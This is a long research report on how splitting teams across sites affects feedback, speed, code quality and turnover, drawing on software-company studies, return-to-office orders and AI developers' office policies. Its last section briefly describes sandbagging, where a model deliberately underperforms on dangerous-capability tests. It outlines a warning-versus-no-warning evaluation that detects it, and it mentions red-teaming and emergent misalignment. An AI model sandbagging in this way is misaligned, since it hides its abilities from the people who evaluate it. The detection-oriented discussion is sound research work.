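A laboratory that has trouble keeping whole teams in different cities connected could instead split each team between sites, so that everyone has close colleagues at another site. But people who need one another every day would then work in different cities. Software companies have the best evidence on the drawbacks, because their systems record who changed which piece of code, when, and what colleagues wrote about the change.

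### Two buildings, ten minutes apart

In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023, revised 2026), Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais followed software engineers at a Fortune 500 online retailer from 2019 to 2024. They define a team as everyone who reports to the same manager. Before the pandemic, 49% of the engineers at the headquarters campus were on onsite teams, whose members all had desks in the same building. Another 34% were on teams split between two headquarters buildings about ten minutes' walk apart, and 17% had teammates in other offices or working from home.

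Emanuel and colleagues mainly compare teams that sat in one building with teams split between two. Whether a team was split often depended on whether a nearby desk was free when someone joined, so selection is a smaller problem than in the citation studies, where researchers mostly chose their distant partners. When the offices closed in 2020, everyone worked from home. If sitting together had caused a difference between the two kinds of team, that difference should have shrunk, and they estimated the change with difference-in-differences.

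They looked mainly at feedback on code. Engineers at the company can't put important code into use until colleagues have reviewed it. Usually one reviewer comes from the engineer's own team and one from outside, and their comments point out mistakes, suggest changes and often explain the reasons. Between August 2019 and December 2020, the 1,055 engineers in the comparison made 29,809 changes to the company's main code and received 174,014 comments.

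While the offices were open, engineers on onsite teams received 1.92 (23.9%) more comments per change than engineers on two-building teams. After the offices closed, the gap was 0.57 comments. With fixed effects for each engineer, the estimated effect of sitting near teammates is 1.47 comments per change, or 18.3%. An engineer typically made two changes a month to the main code, so the effect is about three more comments a month, averaging 16 words each.

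Comments from people outside the team did not fall faster for onsite engineers than for the others. This is evidence against onsite teams having had harder projects in 2019, because harder projects would have drawn more comments from outside reviewers too.

Engineers at this company wrote to each other less once they could no longer talk at their desks. Onsite engineers had asked 48% more follow-up questions during reviews, and this difference disappeared when the offices closed. Such exchanges accounted for about half of the effect on feedback. Nearby teammates probably also give each other advice aloud, in which case the total loss of advice was larger than the drop in written comments.

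### One distant teammate

Engineers on two-building teams received no more feedback than engineers whose teammates were in other states, probably because a daily meeting of ten to fifteen minutes was hardly worth a ten-minute walk each way. Most teams followed a norm of "one Zoom, all Zoom," in which everyone joined by video from their own desk if one person couldn't be in the room.

Under that norm, a single distant member could affect people who still sit side by side. In 2023, Emanuel and colleagues reported that one distant teammate reduced feedback among colleagues in the same building. The 2026 version still includes the finding, but the evidence for it is uneven. Pairs in the same building exchanged 14.5% less feedback if anyone on their team was in another building. The difference is statistically significant, but it comes from comparing different teams, which may have differed in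 other ways.

A stricter test uses new hires who sat in the other building because there was no free desk near their team. After they joined, the original teammates, who hadn't moved, exchanged 1.71 fewer comments per change, relative to teams whose new hire did not disturb the seating. This happened to only 16 teams, with 46 engineers, and the result is not significant at the 5% level. The data are consistent with anything from a loss of 3.7 comments to a slight gain. The estimate is also larger than the 1.47 comments that whole teams lost by going home, so it looks too high.

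It is plausible, but not established, that one distant person weakens the whole team. If so, the yes-or-no rule is a better guide to feedback than the colocation index for a team with nine people in London and one in Toronto. The loss may also depend on how teams choose to meet. Nine people could meet in a room while the tenth dials in, though the tenth would probably be worse off.

### Who gains and who pays

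Newer and younger engineers got most of the extra feedback. When the offices closed, losing proximity reduced feedback by 2.03 comments per change for engineers with less than 16 months at the company and by 1.13 for longer-serving colleagues. Engineers under 29 lost 2.47 comments, while older engineers lost 0.39, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Women lost 3.71 and men 1.01, apparently because women asked fewer people for feedback once they couldn't do it in person. Emanuel and colleagues found no detectable effect among engineers who were neither young nor new.

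It is harder to tell whether the feedback improved the code. The company's data on quality begin only in December 2020, so Emanuel and colleagues used its return-to-office orders of 2022 and 2023. The headquarters occupied one building by then, and the researchers compared onsite teams with teams that had members in other cities or permanently at home. Under the first order, which required two days a week, engineers came in for 0.6 days on average, and the code of onsite teams was no better than that of distributed ones. Under the second, which required three days, they came in for 1.9. Onsite engineers then became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a bug so serious that someone immediately reversed the whole change, which happens to 3.5% of changes. They also became 2.2 points less likely to add files that someone deleted within six months, which happens 15% of the time on average.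 The gains for less experienced engineers were about twice as large.

The gap opened only when teammates began to see much of each other, which supports the idea that meeting caused the improvement. But this comparison is weaker than the one between two buildings, because engineers on distributed teams were older and more often built internal tools. The fall of about two fifths in serious bugs is also large for such a modest difference in contact. On an average weekday during the second order, an onsite engineer shared the office with 27% of their teammates and an engineer on a distributed team with 13%. Days with everyone present may matter more than average contact, and 58% of onsite teams had at least one such day a month, compared with 1% of distributed teams.

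Emanuel and colleagues also found that engineers who had been on onsite teams before the pandemic kept writing better code when everybody worked from home, and that this advantage grew with the months they had spent on such teams. They were 3.1 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug than engineers from two-building teams. Since the average rate was about 3.5%, this implies that engineers from two-building teams introduced such bugs more than twice as often. Three extra written comments a month are unlikely to explain the whole difference, so either spoken advice taught people much more or the two groups differed in some other way.

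Teaching reduced experienced engineers' own output. Before the closures, those on onsite teams made 0.76 fewer changes a month to the main code than those on two-building teams, and the closures removed most of that gap. The effect is large, since a typical engineer makes two such changes a month. Later data covering all of the company's code show the same pattern, which suggests that the onsite engineers were not just working on other parts of the code. After the second return-to-office order, onsite engineers made 11.7% fewer changes than engineers on distributed teams, and the drop was concentrated among experienced engineers. When Emanuel and colleagues presented the results at the company, one senior engineer called them "a punch in the gut". She had felt more productive at home and had worried that it was because she was mentoring less.

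The company also lost some of the benefit of the training when engineers left. While the offices were closed, 1.2% of engineers from onsite teams left for a better job each month, compared with 0.9% of those from two-building teams.

### Research projects that span institutions

Researchers don't review one another's work line by line as engineers do, and projects shared between universities have to deal with separate budgets, rules and employers as well as distance. Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, studied 491 collaborations funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects with more universities produced fewer results, where results included new knowledge, new tools and trained students. These projects also did less to coordinate, for example by agreeing who was responsible for which task or by passing knowledge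 between investigators. In a statistical analysis, this lack of coordination explained the link between more universities and poorer results.

If that relationship is causal, teams could improve their results by coordinating more. But investigators on a project that is going badly have less to coordinate, so poor results may also lead to less coordination. An earlier study by Cummings and Kiesler of 62 projects, which NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science* summarises, found that projects with more disciplines reported as many good outcomes as projects with fewer. Bringing the distant researchers together in person only slightly reduced the harm of having several universities involved.

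Neither study could track abandoned projects. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an open community that writes technical standards for the internet, keeps records of both published and abandoned drafts. Mors and Waguespack (2021), in *Fast Success and Slow Failure*, used these records to follow 5,250 drafts by teams of two or more authors, submitted from 1995 to 2003. The table gives their estimates of the chance that a draft was published and of the days from first submission to publication or abandonment, holding team size, experience and other characteristics equal.

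| Authors | Chance of publication | Days to publication | Days to abandonment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pair over 2,500 miles apart | 18.2% | 616 | 404 |
| Every pair over 2,500 miles apart | 22.1% | 564 | 429 |
| All from one organisation | 15.3% | 671 | 390 |
| All from different organisations | 20.9% | 561 | 423 |

Distant teams succeeded more often and faster, but took longer to give up on drafts that failed. The reported abandonment times understate the relative difference because they include the 180 days a draft takes to expire after its last version. Without those days, distant teams kept a failed draft going for about 249 days and nearby teams for 224, a difference of 11%.

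Mors and Waguespack calculated the effect on a team that takes on one project after another. In 10,000 days, a distant team would publish 4.82 drafts and a nearby team 4.11. The distant team's higher success rate alone would put it 22% ahead, but the time it loses on failures reduces its lead to 17%. If the distant team took 529 days to abandon a failing draft, its advantage would disappear.

The higher success rate probably comes from how the teams formed, not from distance. The authors were volunteers who chose their partners, and Mors and Waguespack think people accept the trouble of working with someone far away only when the idea looks good. A laboratory that assigns people to distributed teams would not get this advantage, but its failed projects might still take longer to end if distant colleagues find it harder to agree to stop. Mors and Waguespack also suggest that the extra effort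 of starting a distant project makes people reluctant to abandon it. However, someone who sought out a faraway partner because they believed in an idea might be slow to give it up wherever they worked.

### Why changes took longer at Lucent

Standards authors could work largely in parallel, whereas engineers on one product wait for each other. Herbsleb and Mockus measured this delay at Lucent, a telecommunications company, in *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development*. They used Lucent's records of modification requests (each for one specific fix or feature) from July 1997 to July 1999. In a department with sites in Britain, Germany and India, requests handled at one site took 5 days on average, and requests involving several sites took 12.7. They wrote up that analysis before looking at a second department, split between the American Midwest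 and Ireland, where the averages were 7 and 18 days. In both departments, requests involving several sites took about two and a half times as long.

These are raw averages, and some single-site requests needed only one person. When Herbsleb and Mockus held the number of people, the size of the change and the number of modules equal, requests across sites were no slower than others. They argue that distance slowed the work by drawing more people into it. An engineer who knows whom to ask down the corridor can settle a question with one colleague, but may have to involve several people at a site they don't know. If so, controlling for the number of people hides the harm, just as controlling for reference lists might hide part of the benefit of being onsite. Their data fit this account well, though they can't rule out that some requests spread to a second site because they needed more people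 from the start.

A survey of the first department supports the idea that engineers had trouble finding the right person. Respondents dealt with about 16 people a week at their own site and 5 elsewhere. They waited for information or a decision about twice a month from their own site and about as often from other sites, but the waits lasted 0.9 days for their own site and 2.4 days for the others. They did not see more disagreement over priorities between sites than within them. They also said they helped overloaded colleagues at other sites as much as local ones, but that distant colleagues helped them less. These answers can't both be true of everyone, which suggests that people don't notice much of the help they get from other sites.

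Splitting a team between sites may not always cause delay. *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?*, a study of Microsoft, describes research on IBM's Jazz project, which engineers built at five sites around the world. That research found only a very weak correlation between the number of sites and how long a task took.

### The Windows Vista exception

The Microsoft study *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2009) is the best counterexample to the idea that splitting a team harms its work. It covered more than 3,000 components of Windows Vista, which a few thousand developers built in 59 buildings across Asia, Europe and North America. The researchers classed a component as distributed if no single place accounted for at least 75% of the changes to it, and counted failures in the six months after release.

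Distributed components had about 9% more failures in the main comparison. Controlling for the number of developers reduced the gap to under 5%, which was no longer statistically significant. The lower figure may understate the effect, because the Lucent result suggests that splitting a component may itself bring in more developers. But even 9% is small, about one extra failure in a component that would otherwise have had ten.

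How far apart the sites were hardly mattered. Before controls, components split between nearby buildings had about 15% more failures than components built in one building, while components split between continents had 5% fewer. Similarly, at the retailer, being a ten-minute walk apart reduced feedback as much as being several states apart. Bird and colleagues found little difference in the components' size, complexity, dependencies or frequency of changes, so managers probably had not sent only the easy ones abroad.

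Bird and colleagues base their explanation on conversations with managers and senior developers, and say they have not shown that any of the factors they cite caused the result. Microsoft's sites had worked together for years, with the same pay scale and no threat that one would close if another did better. Every site used the same tools and worked to the same release date. Each piece of code had one developer clearly in charge of it from design to maintenance, and engineers at different sites often had the same direct manager. Early in the project, some engineers and executives moved from headquarters in Redmond to Hyderabad, India. Many had been at the company for more than ten years, most were originally from India, and they became go-betweens trusted at both sites.

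The study measures failures, not time, so it doesn't contradict the delays at Lucent. It also doesn't measure training. A site could ship reliable code for years while its newcomers learned less than they would have elsewhere.

### What makes a split cheap or costly

Vista's components were easy to divide. On average, one engineer made 49% of the changes to a component, so even a distributed component usually had somebody who knew most of it. Bird and colleagues also cite a Motorola project with sites in six countries, whose engineers recommended giving each site a whole piece of the product for its whole life. Dividing the work this way postpones some of the coordination but doesn't remove it. In a case study at Lucent, Herbsleb and Grinter found that fitting the parts together was the hardest stage of the project, largely because informal communication between sites had broken down. Planners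 can assign each site its work only if they can foresee how the parts will fit together, which is harder for an open research question.

Shared history seems to reduce the harm of splitting a team more reliably than any tool does. Cummings and Kiesler examined 3,911 pairs of collaborators and found that distance did less harm to pairs who had already worked on a project together. In the internet standards data, teams whose members had written together before were more likely to publish and took less time. Part of this is selection, since people tend to repeat partnerships that went well. But the contrast between Lucent and Microsoft also suggests that shared history matters. Lucent's sites had little of it. Lucent had bought the German site about a year before the study, and the British site, the Irish site and one of the Indian sites were around three years old. A new laboratory that opened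 several sites at once and split its teams between them would be more like Lucent than Microsoft.

It is less clear how much overlapping working hours matter. Lin, Frey and Wu found a lower share of disruptive papers among teams that crossed time zones, but those teams were also further apart. At the retailer, engineers ten minutes from each other kept the same hours and still lost the feedback. At Lucent, split work took about two and a half times as long in both departments, although the British and German sites are one hour apart and the Irish and Midwestern ones about six. Redmond and Hyderabad are at least twelve hours apart, so ordinary working days there don't overlap, yet the components were no worse. Microsoft made up for this with daily conference calls, and the sites alternated weeks of coming in early or staying late.

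A large time difference clearly slows down any exchange that goes back and forth. Suppose an engineer in London sends code to a reviewer in San Francisco, eight hours behind, and they settle it in three rounds of questions and answers. In one office, that could take an afternoon. If both work from nine to five local time, each round takes a day. People on such a team might stop asking follow-up questions, which accounted for about half of the extra feedback at the retailer.

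How much a team loses by being split depends most on how much training its members need. When experienced engineers at the retailer worked apart, they lost little feedback and wrote more code, so a distributed team whose members already know the work and one another may lose almost nothing. A newcomer alone at a second site is close to the worst case, because they have the most to learn and nobody beside them to ask. The retailer seems to have hired with this in mind. While its offices were open, the people it hired at headquarters were seven to ten years younger than those it hired into distributed roles, and during the closures it hired older engineers everywhere. Some of that may reflect who wanted remote jobs. An employer can also rely on hiring experienced people only while other employers keep training them.

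## What do companies' return-to-office decisions show?

If working apart reduces feedback to newcomers as much as it did at the online retailer, other employers have a reason to bring their staff together. Several large technology companies have ordered staff to work from the office on a set number of days, and their executives say that people do better work side by side. Executives can see their own companies' data, so their decisions deserve some weight. But executives can be wrong, and they can have reasons other than output for these orders, such as getting people to leave.

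### What large employers require

Amazon has one of the strictest rules. It had asked staff to work in the office three days a week since May 2023. In September 2024 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, published a memo raising that to five days from 2 January 2025. Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying that being together makes it easier to absorb the company's culture, invent things and learn from colleagues. The order covers about 350,000 corporate staff. Shibu, in *'Not a Cost Play'*, reports that 91% of the 2,500 employees who answered a survey that September were dissatisfied with it. Amazon still enforced the rule in January 2026. Storyboard18's *Amazon tightens in-office mandate oversight with new monitoring tool* (2026) describes a dashboard that shows managers how many hours each person spends in the office, and in which building.

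Microsoft's *Flexible work update* (2025) gave staff near its Puget Sound headquarters, outside Seattle, until the end of February 2026 to start coming in three days a week. Microsoft's other American and international offices were to follow later that year, according to Hoodline (2026), and managers largely decide which days people come in. Google has asked most office staff to come in about three days a week since 2022. Instagram, which Meta owns, called its American staff in five days a week from February 2026. Black Enterprise's *Return-To-Office Mandates Pushing Out Highly Skilled Workers, Study Shows* lists Paramount and Home Depot among the other companies that want staff in five days a week.

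Riot Games, which makes the video game *League of Legends* and has 2,600 staff in Los Angeles, relaxed its attendance rule instead. For two years it had required everyone to come in on Tuesdays, Wednesdays and Thursdays. In January 2026 it reduced the requirement to roughly three days a month and let team leaders ask for more when needed. Attendance in 2026 is about 15% above the average of earlier years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How one L.A. company ditched rigid office mandates and got workers back*.

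That result is surprising, but it's a weak test of the new rule. If the average of earlier years includes 2022 and 2023, when people were still gradually returning to the office, attendance could have exceeded that average under any policy. Riot also started a series of office talks as it relaxed the rule, which could have raised attendance. The company says productivity rose as well, but gives a figure only for attendance.

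An attendance rule also doesn't guarantee that teammates meet. A Microsoft engineer in Dublin whose whole team is near Seattle could follow the rule by going to the Dublin office every day without ever seeing a teammate. Engineers on distributed teams at the online retailer were in much the same position under its three-day order. Amazon requires five days but has headquarters in both Puget Sound and Arlington, Virginia, as well as offices across Europe. Its dashboard flags people who go to a building other than their assigned one, but this brings teammates together only if the company has assigned them to the same building.

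### Attendance and research sites at AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI models also combine attendance rules with several research sites. In its 2025 job advertisements, OpenAI asked for three days a week in the office. Most of its researchers were in San Francisco, but it had opened a London office in 2023 and announced one in Zurich in December 2024, after hiring three Google DeepMind researchers who worked there. Anthropic advertised research posts in San Francisco, New York, Seattle, London and Zurich, and asked staff to be in one of its offices at least a quarter of the time, or just over one day a week.

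Google DeepMind, headquartered in London, followed Google's policy of three office days a week. It also had researchers in California, New York, Zurich, Paris and Canada, and it inherited many of these sites when Google merged DeepMind with its Brain team in 2023. Meta required three office days a week from September 2023. Its older AI laboratory had long had groups in Menlo Park, New York, Paris and Montreal, but in 2025 Meta concentrated a new group working on its most advanced models in Menlo Park. Elon Musk's xAI came closest to a single campus, since it expected most technical recruits to live in the San Francisco Bay Area or move there.

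Companies growing this fast often revise their attendance rules, so the exact number of office days matters less than the pattern. Four of the five asked people to come to an office while running research offices on at least two continents. They evidently want people in an office but don't think everyone needs to be on the same campus. One reason may be that some of the people a company wants to hire already live elsewhere and won't move, as the Zurich office suggests.

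Comparing the five developers' models can't show which office arrangement works best. The developers differ enormously in money, computing power and age, and each has changed its staffing while its models improved. Five companies are too few to separate the effect of office rules from these other factors.

### Are the orders evidence about output?

Amy Coleman, Microsoft's head of human resources, justified the three-day rule by writing that "the data is clear" and that people who work together in person more often "deliver stronger results", Quartz reported. Microsoft may well have such data. But if it compares people who come in often with people who rarely do, it has the same selection problem as the citation studies, because ambitious staff may come in more often to be seen. Because the rule started at different times in different places, Microsoft could test it better by comparing how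 output changed near Seattle with how it changed at the offices that started later.

If return-to-office orders mainly reflected what each company knew about its output, the kind of work a company does should be among the best predictors of its policy. Flynn, Ghent and Nair (2024), in *Determinants and Consequences of Return to Office Policies*, checked this for the Russell 3000, an index of the largest American listed companies. They searched news and company statements from March 2020 to June 2023, found explicit policies for 800 firms and added 353 from a commercial database. Among firms that announced a policy, only about a tenth wanted everyone in the office full time, and about a tenth were fully remote.

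Flynn and colleagues found that larger firms, and firms with older or male chief executives, were more likely to impose strict return-to-office rules, even among firms in similar industries and cities. These traits predicted strict rules more consistently than the local economic conditions in their model did, although firms in cities with expensive offices chose more remote work. A chief executive's age seems unlikely to change how much engineers gain from sitting together. The link with size is more ambiguous, since a large company may have more to gain from coordination.

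Flynn and colleagues also looked at share prices when firms announced their policies and found no significant reaction. If investors had expected strict rules to raise profits much, an average over hundreds of firms should have shown it. The researchers point out that investors may know no more than executives do, or that each firm may already have chosen the policy that suits it. The sample also ends before Amazon's five-day office order.

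Evidence on profits points to a similar conclusion, but it is weak. Yuye Ding and Mark Ma studied S&P 500 firms that issued return-to-office orders and concluded, according to the University of Pittsburgh's summary, that the orders hurt job satisfaction without improving performance. They think managers use the orders to regain control and to blame staff for poor results. The study covered 137 firms from June 2019 to January 2023, and satisfaction fell at 99% of the firms with orders, according to Fortune (2024). Such a uniform fall suggests that something else was also lowering satisfaction. Many orders were also only months old when the data ended, which left very little time for better teamwork to affect a large company's profits.

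### Three days against five

The best test of office attendance requirements is a randomised trial at Trip.com, a Chinese travel company with about 35,000 staff, reported in *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024). The trial ran from August 2021 to January 2022 with 1,612 graduates in engineering, marketing and finance. Those with odd-numbered birthdays could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the other participants came in all five days. This roughly compares Microsoft's current attendance requirement with Amazon's.

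Over the six months, about 59 people in the five-day group quit (7.2%), compared with about 38 in the hybrid group (4.8%). Advocates of hybrid work often cite this reduction of a third. The difference is barely significant at the 5% level, and the data are consistent with anything from almost no difference to a drop of nearly five percentage points.

The results on performance are more precise. Managers, colleagues and subordinates contributed to six-monthly reviews that decide pay and promotion. In the four reviews up to June 2023, the two groups' average scores never differed by more than 0.06 on a five-point scale, and the data rule out a gap much larger than 0.15. The groups also had similar promotion rates and, among people whose jobs call for innovation, similar innovation scores. The amount of code that 653 engineers submitted was also similar across the groups.

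However, Trip.com extended hybrid work to everyone after the trial, so the two-year follow-up compares the reviews of people who had all been allowed to work from home for some time. It shows that an extra six months of hybrid work did no lasting harm to the people who had it, but not how two years of hybrid work compares with two years in the office.

A second problem is that Trip.com randomised individuals rather than teams. On a Wednesday, about half of a typical team could be at home, so the people with even birthdays worked in an office with missing colleagues. If an absence harms everyone on the team equally, both groups would do slightly worse and comparing them would not reveal the harm. This is plausible, because some of the retailer's data suggest that one distant teammate reduces feedback among the others. However, Bloom and colleagues checked whether people did worse when their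 manager was in the hybrid group and found no difference.

Even so, the trial is good evidence that working from home two days a week has little downside for experienced staff. The participants had been at the company for 6.4 years on average, and they sat with their teammates on the other three days. The trial is much weaker evidence about teams that never share an office.

Before the trial, the 395 managers expected hybrid work to reduce their own productivity by 2.6% on average. Afterwards, they estimated that it increased productivity by 1.0%, close to the estimate of other staff. These estimates don't measure output, but the change is a reason to be careful with the opinions of executives who haven't tried hybrid work.

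### When nobody comes in

HCL Technologies, the Indian company that Gibbs and colleagues studied, is a harder case because its staff worked from home full time. How much their output per hour fell depends on how HCL measured work.

Output was the share of a monthly target that each person completed, counting only work that met the client's standards. Average output was 100.8% before the closure and 100.3% after, and the most common score was exactly 100%. People mostly worked until they hit the target, so this measure could hardly have shown an improvement.

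The estimate therefore rests mainly on hours, which HCL measured with two tools. The first recorded active use of work programs, and its average rose from 5.1 to 7.0 hours a day. The second, used for a smaller group, also counted short breaks, and its average rose from 44.7 to 49.0 hours a week. With output flat, those raw averages would imply that output per hour fell by more than a quarter on the first measure but only about 9% on the second. The first tool would also have missed an unplanned chat at a colleague's desk but counted a video call at home as work. Gibbs and colleagues argue that such chats explain at most a small part of the result, because the time between a person's first and last activity of the day also grew, from 7.6 to 9.2 hours.

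They also report that staff dealt with fewer colleagues after they started working from home, but the fall appears only after adjusting for an upward trend, and the data include just ten weeks before the closure. The raw average number of contacts inside the company rose from 19 to 23.

The change in supervision is easier to believe. One-to-one meetings with a manager fell from about one every five or six weeks to one every nine. Output fell slightly among newer employees and stayed about the same among longer-serving ones. That fits the findings at the retailer, where newer engineers lost the most feedback.

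Going from five office days a week to three did not visibly reduce productivity at Trip.com, while going from five to none seems to have reduced it somewhat at HCL. But HCL's staff went home during a pandemic, so the two companies differ in more than the number of office days, and comparing them doesn't show that the first few days matter most.

### Who leaves after an order

A return-to-office order can also change output by changing who works at the company. Ding, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Return-to-Office Mandates and the Hidden Cost of Brain Drain*, used LinkedIn profiles to follow more than three million employees at 54 large technology and financial firms that issued orders between 2020 and 2023. Using difference-in-differences, they found that staff turnover rose by 13% to 14% after an order. At a technology firm that loses about 6% of its staff each quarter, that would mean a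 little under one extra departure per hundred employees each quarter.

Middle and senior managers left in greater numbers than junior staff, and people with more skills left in greater numbers than people with fewer. Departures rose nearly three times as much among women as among men. Firms took 63 days to fill a vacancy instead of 51, and their hiring rate fell by 17%. More of the people who left took a job at the same level or lower, which suggests they wanted flexibility more than a promotion.

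Press reports often repeat a larger figure. Black Enterprise reports that Ma told CNBC that skilled employees are 77% more likely than less skilled ones to leave after a return-to-office order, and senior employees 36% more likely than junior ones. As worded, this compares the groups only after the order. Skilled employees may already have been leaving more often before it, so the relevant figure is how much the gap widened.

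Van Dijcke, Gunsilius and Wright (2024), in *Return to Office and the Tenure Distribution*, studied three companies that issued return-to-office orders in 2022, before the industry's wave of layoffs. Microsoft asked for half the working week in the office, Apple for one day and SpaceX for 40 hours. The researchers used online résumés to build a "synthetic Microsoft", a mix of similar firms without an order, weighted so that its workforce matched Microsoft's before April 2022. They estimated the order's effect from any gap that opened between the two afterwards.

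Within three months, the share of Microsoft staff in trainee, entry-level and manager positions was about 1.7 percentage points higher than in the synthetic company. Tenure among the longest-serving staff was about two months shorter. To test whether chance could explain these differences, Van Dijcke and colleagues repeated the analysis for each of the 31 other firms as if it had issued a return-to-office order. After adjusting for how well the method had matched each firm beforehand, Microsoft's change in job titles was the largest of the 32, and its change in tenure was the second largest.

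The shift at SpaceX was larger, at up to five points, and Van Dijcke and colleagues suggest that stricter orders have larger effects. Their three companies offer little support for that, because Apple required only one day a week in the office, yet its shift of up to two points was no smaller than Microsoft's.

Van Dijcke and colleagues found no measurable rise in the number of people leaving Microsoft, but the mix of leavers changed. The average leaver had been there 111 days longer than the synthetic company would predict, and the share of leavers with senior titles was 8.4 points higher. The lack of a measurable rise is compatible with the 13% to 14% rise in departures that Ding and colleagues found. About 1.6% of Microsoft's staff left each month, so a 14% rise would add only 0.2 points, far less than the change of about 1.5 points that Van Dijcke and colleagues could reliably detect.

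Fewer than 5% of staff left in the quarter, however, so an 8.4-point change among leavers would shift the whole workforce by only about 0.4 points, a quarter of the estimated 1.7. Graduate hiring may account for some of the rest. In June 2022 entry-level staff appear to have made up 62.6% of Microsoft's new hires, compared with 46.4% at the synthetic company, though Van Dijcke and colleagues treat the difference as minor. Senior staff probably did leave, but in smaller numbers than the shift in job titles suggests.

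Microsoft and Apple disputed the findings, according to Fortune (2024). If total departures barely changed, a company's overall attrition rate would look normal even as it lost more of its experienced people.

At Amazon and Google, which issued orders in 2023, Van Dijcke and colleagues found that the effect seemed to vanish. They think this is because people had fewer places to go, since layoffs had spread across the industry and more employers wanted staff in the office. Both companies had also just laid people off, which makes the result hard to interpret. Their explanation is plausible, and staff do seem to have become less willing to quit. In one survey, the share who said they would quit or look for a remote job if they had to return full time fell from 91% in January 2025 to 40% that December. But AI researchers with several rival offers are more like Microsoft's senior staff in 2022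 than like the average office worker in 2025.

The Trip.com trial seems to contradict both American studies about which employees care most about remote work. Hybrid work cut the quit rate among non-managers from 8.6% to 5.3%, but among managers the rate was 3.0% in the office group and 3.1% in the hybrid group. Only about a dozen of the 395 managers quit, so the trial could have missed a large effect. Employees may also mind losing the option to work remotely more than never having had it. The evidence on women is also mixed. Their quit rate at Trip.com roughly halved under hybrid work, which fits Ding and colleagues' finding, but Van Dijcke and colleagues found no sign that Microsoft's return-to-office order pushed out more women than men.

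Full-time attendance does not always drive people away either. In Fortune's *Dropbox called hybrid work 'the worst of both worlds.'* (2026), Radostina Purvanova and Alanah Mitchell report very low turnover at three financial companies whose staff they followed from 2022 to 2025, one fully back in the office, one fully remote and one hybrid. Support for the office rule rose from 50% to 60%. Support for the hybrid rule rose from 44% to 63%, but half of the people who had liked it in 2022 no longer did. With one company of each kind, the differences may have little to do with the rules, but staff evidently can get used to quite different arrangements.

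### Orders that make people leave on purpose

Some employers may not mind the departures. Nicholas Bloom, the Stanford economist who led the Trip.com trial, told CNBC that requiring everyone to come in five days a week is one way to lose 5% to 10% of staff, and that people who quit don't need redundancy packages. At Amazon, 5% of corporate staff would be about 17,500 people.

Jassy has denied that the five-day order was a cost measure or a "backdoor layoff", and Microsoft said its rule was "not about reducing headcount". Van Dijcke and colleagues also doubt that the companies they studied intended the losses, arguing that no company would want to lose so many senior people or could have predicted so precisely who would leave. When they applied their method to Microsoft's layoffs of January 2023, they found no significant change in tenure or seniority. This suggests that a return-to-office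 order is a worse way to cut staff than a layoff, because the company can't choose who leaves.

That argument is convincing for 2022, when technology companies were hiring fast, but weaker for Amazon in 2024. The memo that ordered staff back five days a week also announced a plan to cut layers of management (Fortune, 2024), and managers are among the people most likely to leave after such an order. The order would therefore have suited Amazon's plans even if attendance did not raise output, though Jassy may sincerely believe that people invent more when they are together.

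## Which parts of frontier safety research depend on people being together?

An attendance rule covers all of a researcher's work, but distance probably harms some of that work much more than the rest. Nobody appears to have measured how much remote work harms each task in AI safety research, so matching those tasks to the conceptual and technical work in Lin, Frey and Wu's study is an inference. The match is closer for some tasks than for others.

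### One question, from worry to report

If distance harms any part of safety research, it should harm the early stage, when researchers turn a worry into a question that an experiment can answer. For example, a laboratory that wants to know whether a new model sandbags, meaning that it does badly on purpose in tests for dangerous abilities, must first work out why a model would hold back, how it could tell that it was in a test, and how to distinguish sandbagging from incompetence. This stage is mostly talk about half-formed ideas, so it closely resembles conceiving research, which scientists did less often in distributed teams. But it may last only a week or two, which a visit could cover. Safety researchers also argue about unfinished ideas in public more than most scientists do, in long posts on sites such as the Alignment Forum, so a newcomer working elsewhere can read much of what scientists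 in other fields would hear only in person.

The team then designs an evaluation. It might write 300 questions that the model can normally answer and ask them twice, the second time with a warning that a high score will lead the model's makers to restrict it. If the score falls from 90% to 60% after the warning, the model is probably holding back. Choosing that comparison is conceptual work, while writing the questions and the grading code is technical work that people in different cities can divide. The hard part is deciding whether odd results in a pilot run mean that the questions are ambiguous or that the model is doing something new. That judgement relies on tacit knowledge, so evaluation design probably falls about halfway between the two kinds of work.

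Running the finished test is the clearest case of work that can be divided between sites. A researcher sends the questions to a model in a data centre that may be far from everyone on the team, and all the sites can see the results at once. Distance also barely affected who performed experiments in Lin and colleagues' data. Training a large model is harder to divide, for example when a team teaches a model to sandbag to check whether the test detects it. Long training runs fail in ways that no manual lists, and the person who has seen a particular failure may work at the other site.

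An interpretability researcher would look for a pattern of activity inside the model that appears when it holds back but not when it is simply wrong. This work resembles data analysis, which Lin and colleagues class as technical. Doing it in person may help because each chart changes the next question, and two people at one screen can get through ten charts in an afternoon. The drop in data analysis among distributed teams also suggests that it is hard to divide. The tools, however, are easy to share. For instance, Google DeepMind has published software that anyone can use to split the activity of its open Gemma models into more readable parts.

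Red-teaming means attacking a model or its safeguards to find weaknesses. Twenty people can attack separately, and people with different backgrounds will try different methods, so spreading them out may help. They mainly need a shared record of what worked. As long as the attackers don't need secret knowledge, red-teaming seems the second easiest of the six tasks to divide, after running tests.

Lin and colleagues' study also counts writing up as conceptual work. Much of the drafting is easy to share, but agreeing how strong a claim to make is harder. A company may make a different decision about releasing a model if it reads "the model can't do this" rather than "we couldn't get the model to do this". Colleagues will usually settle a disagreement about that wording faster in conversation than in comments on a draft.

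### Who did what in recent projects

Safety projects already span cities quite often, although their author lists show institutions, not where people worked. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a version of which appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, found that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Its eight authors listed institutions in Berkeley, London, Warsaw and Toronto, so a distributed team can evidently come up with a surprising result. But five of the eight had published a paper together a month earlier, on whether models can describe habits they learned in training, and this kind of shared history seems to reduce the harm of distance.

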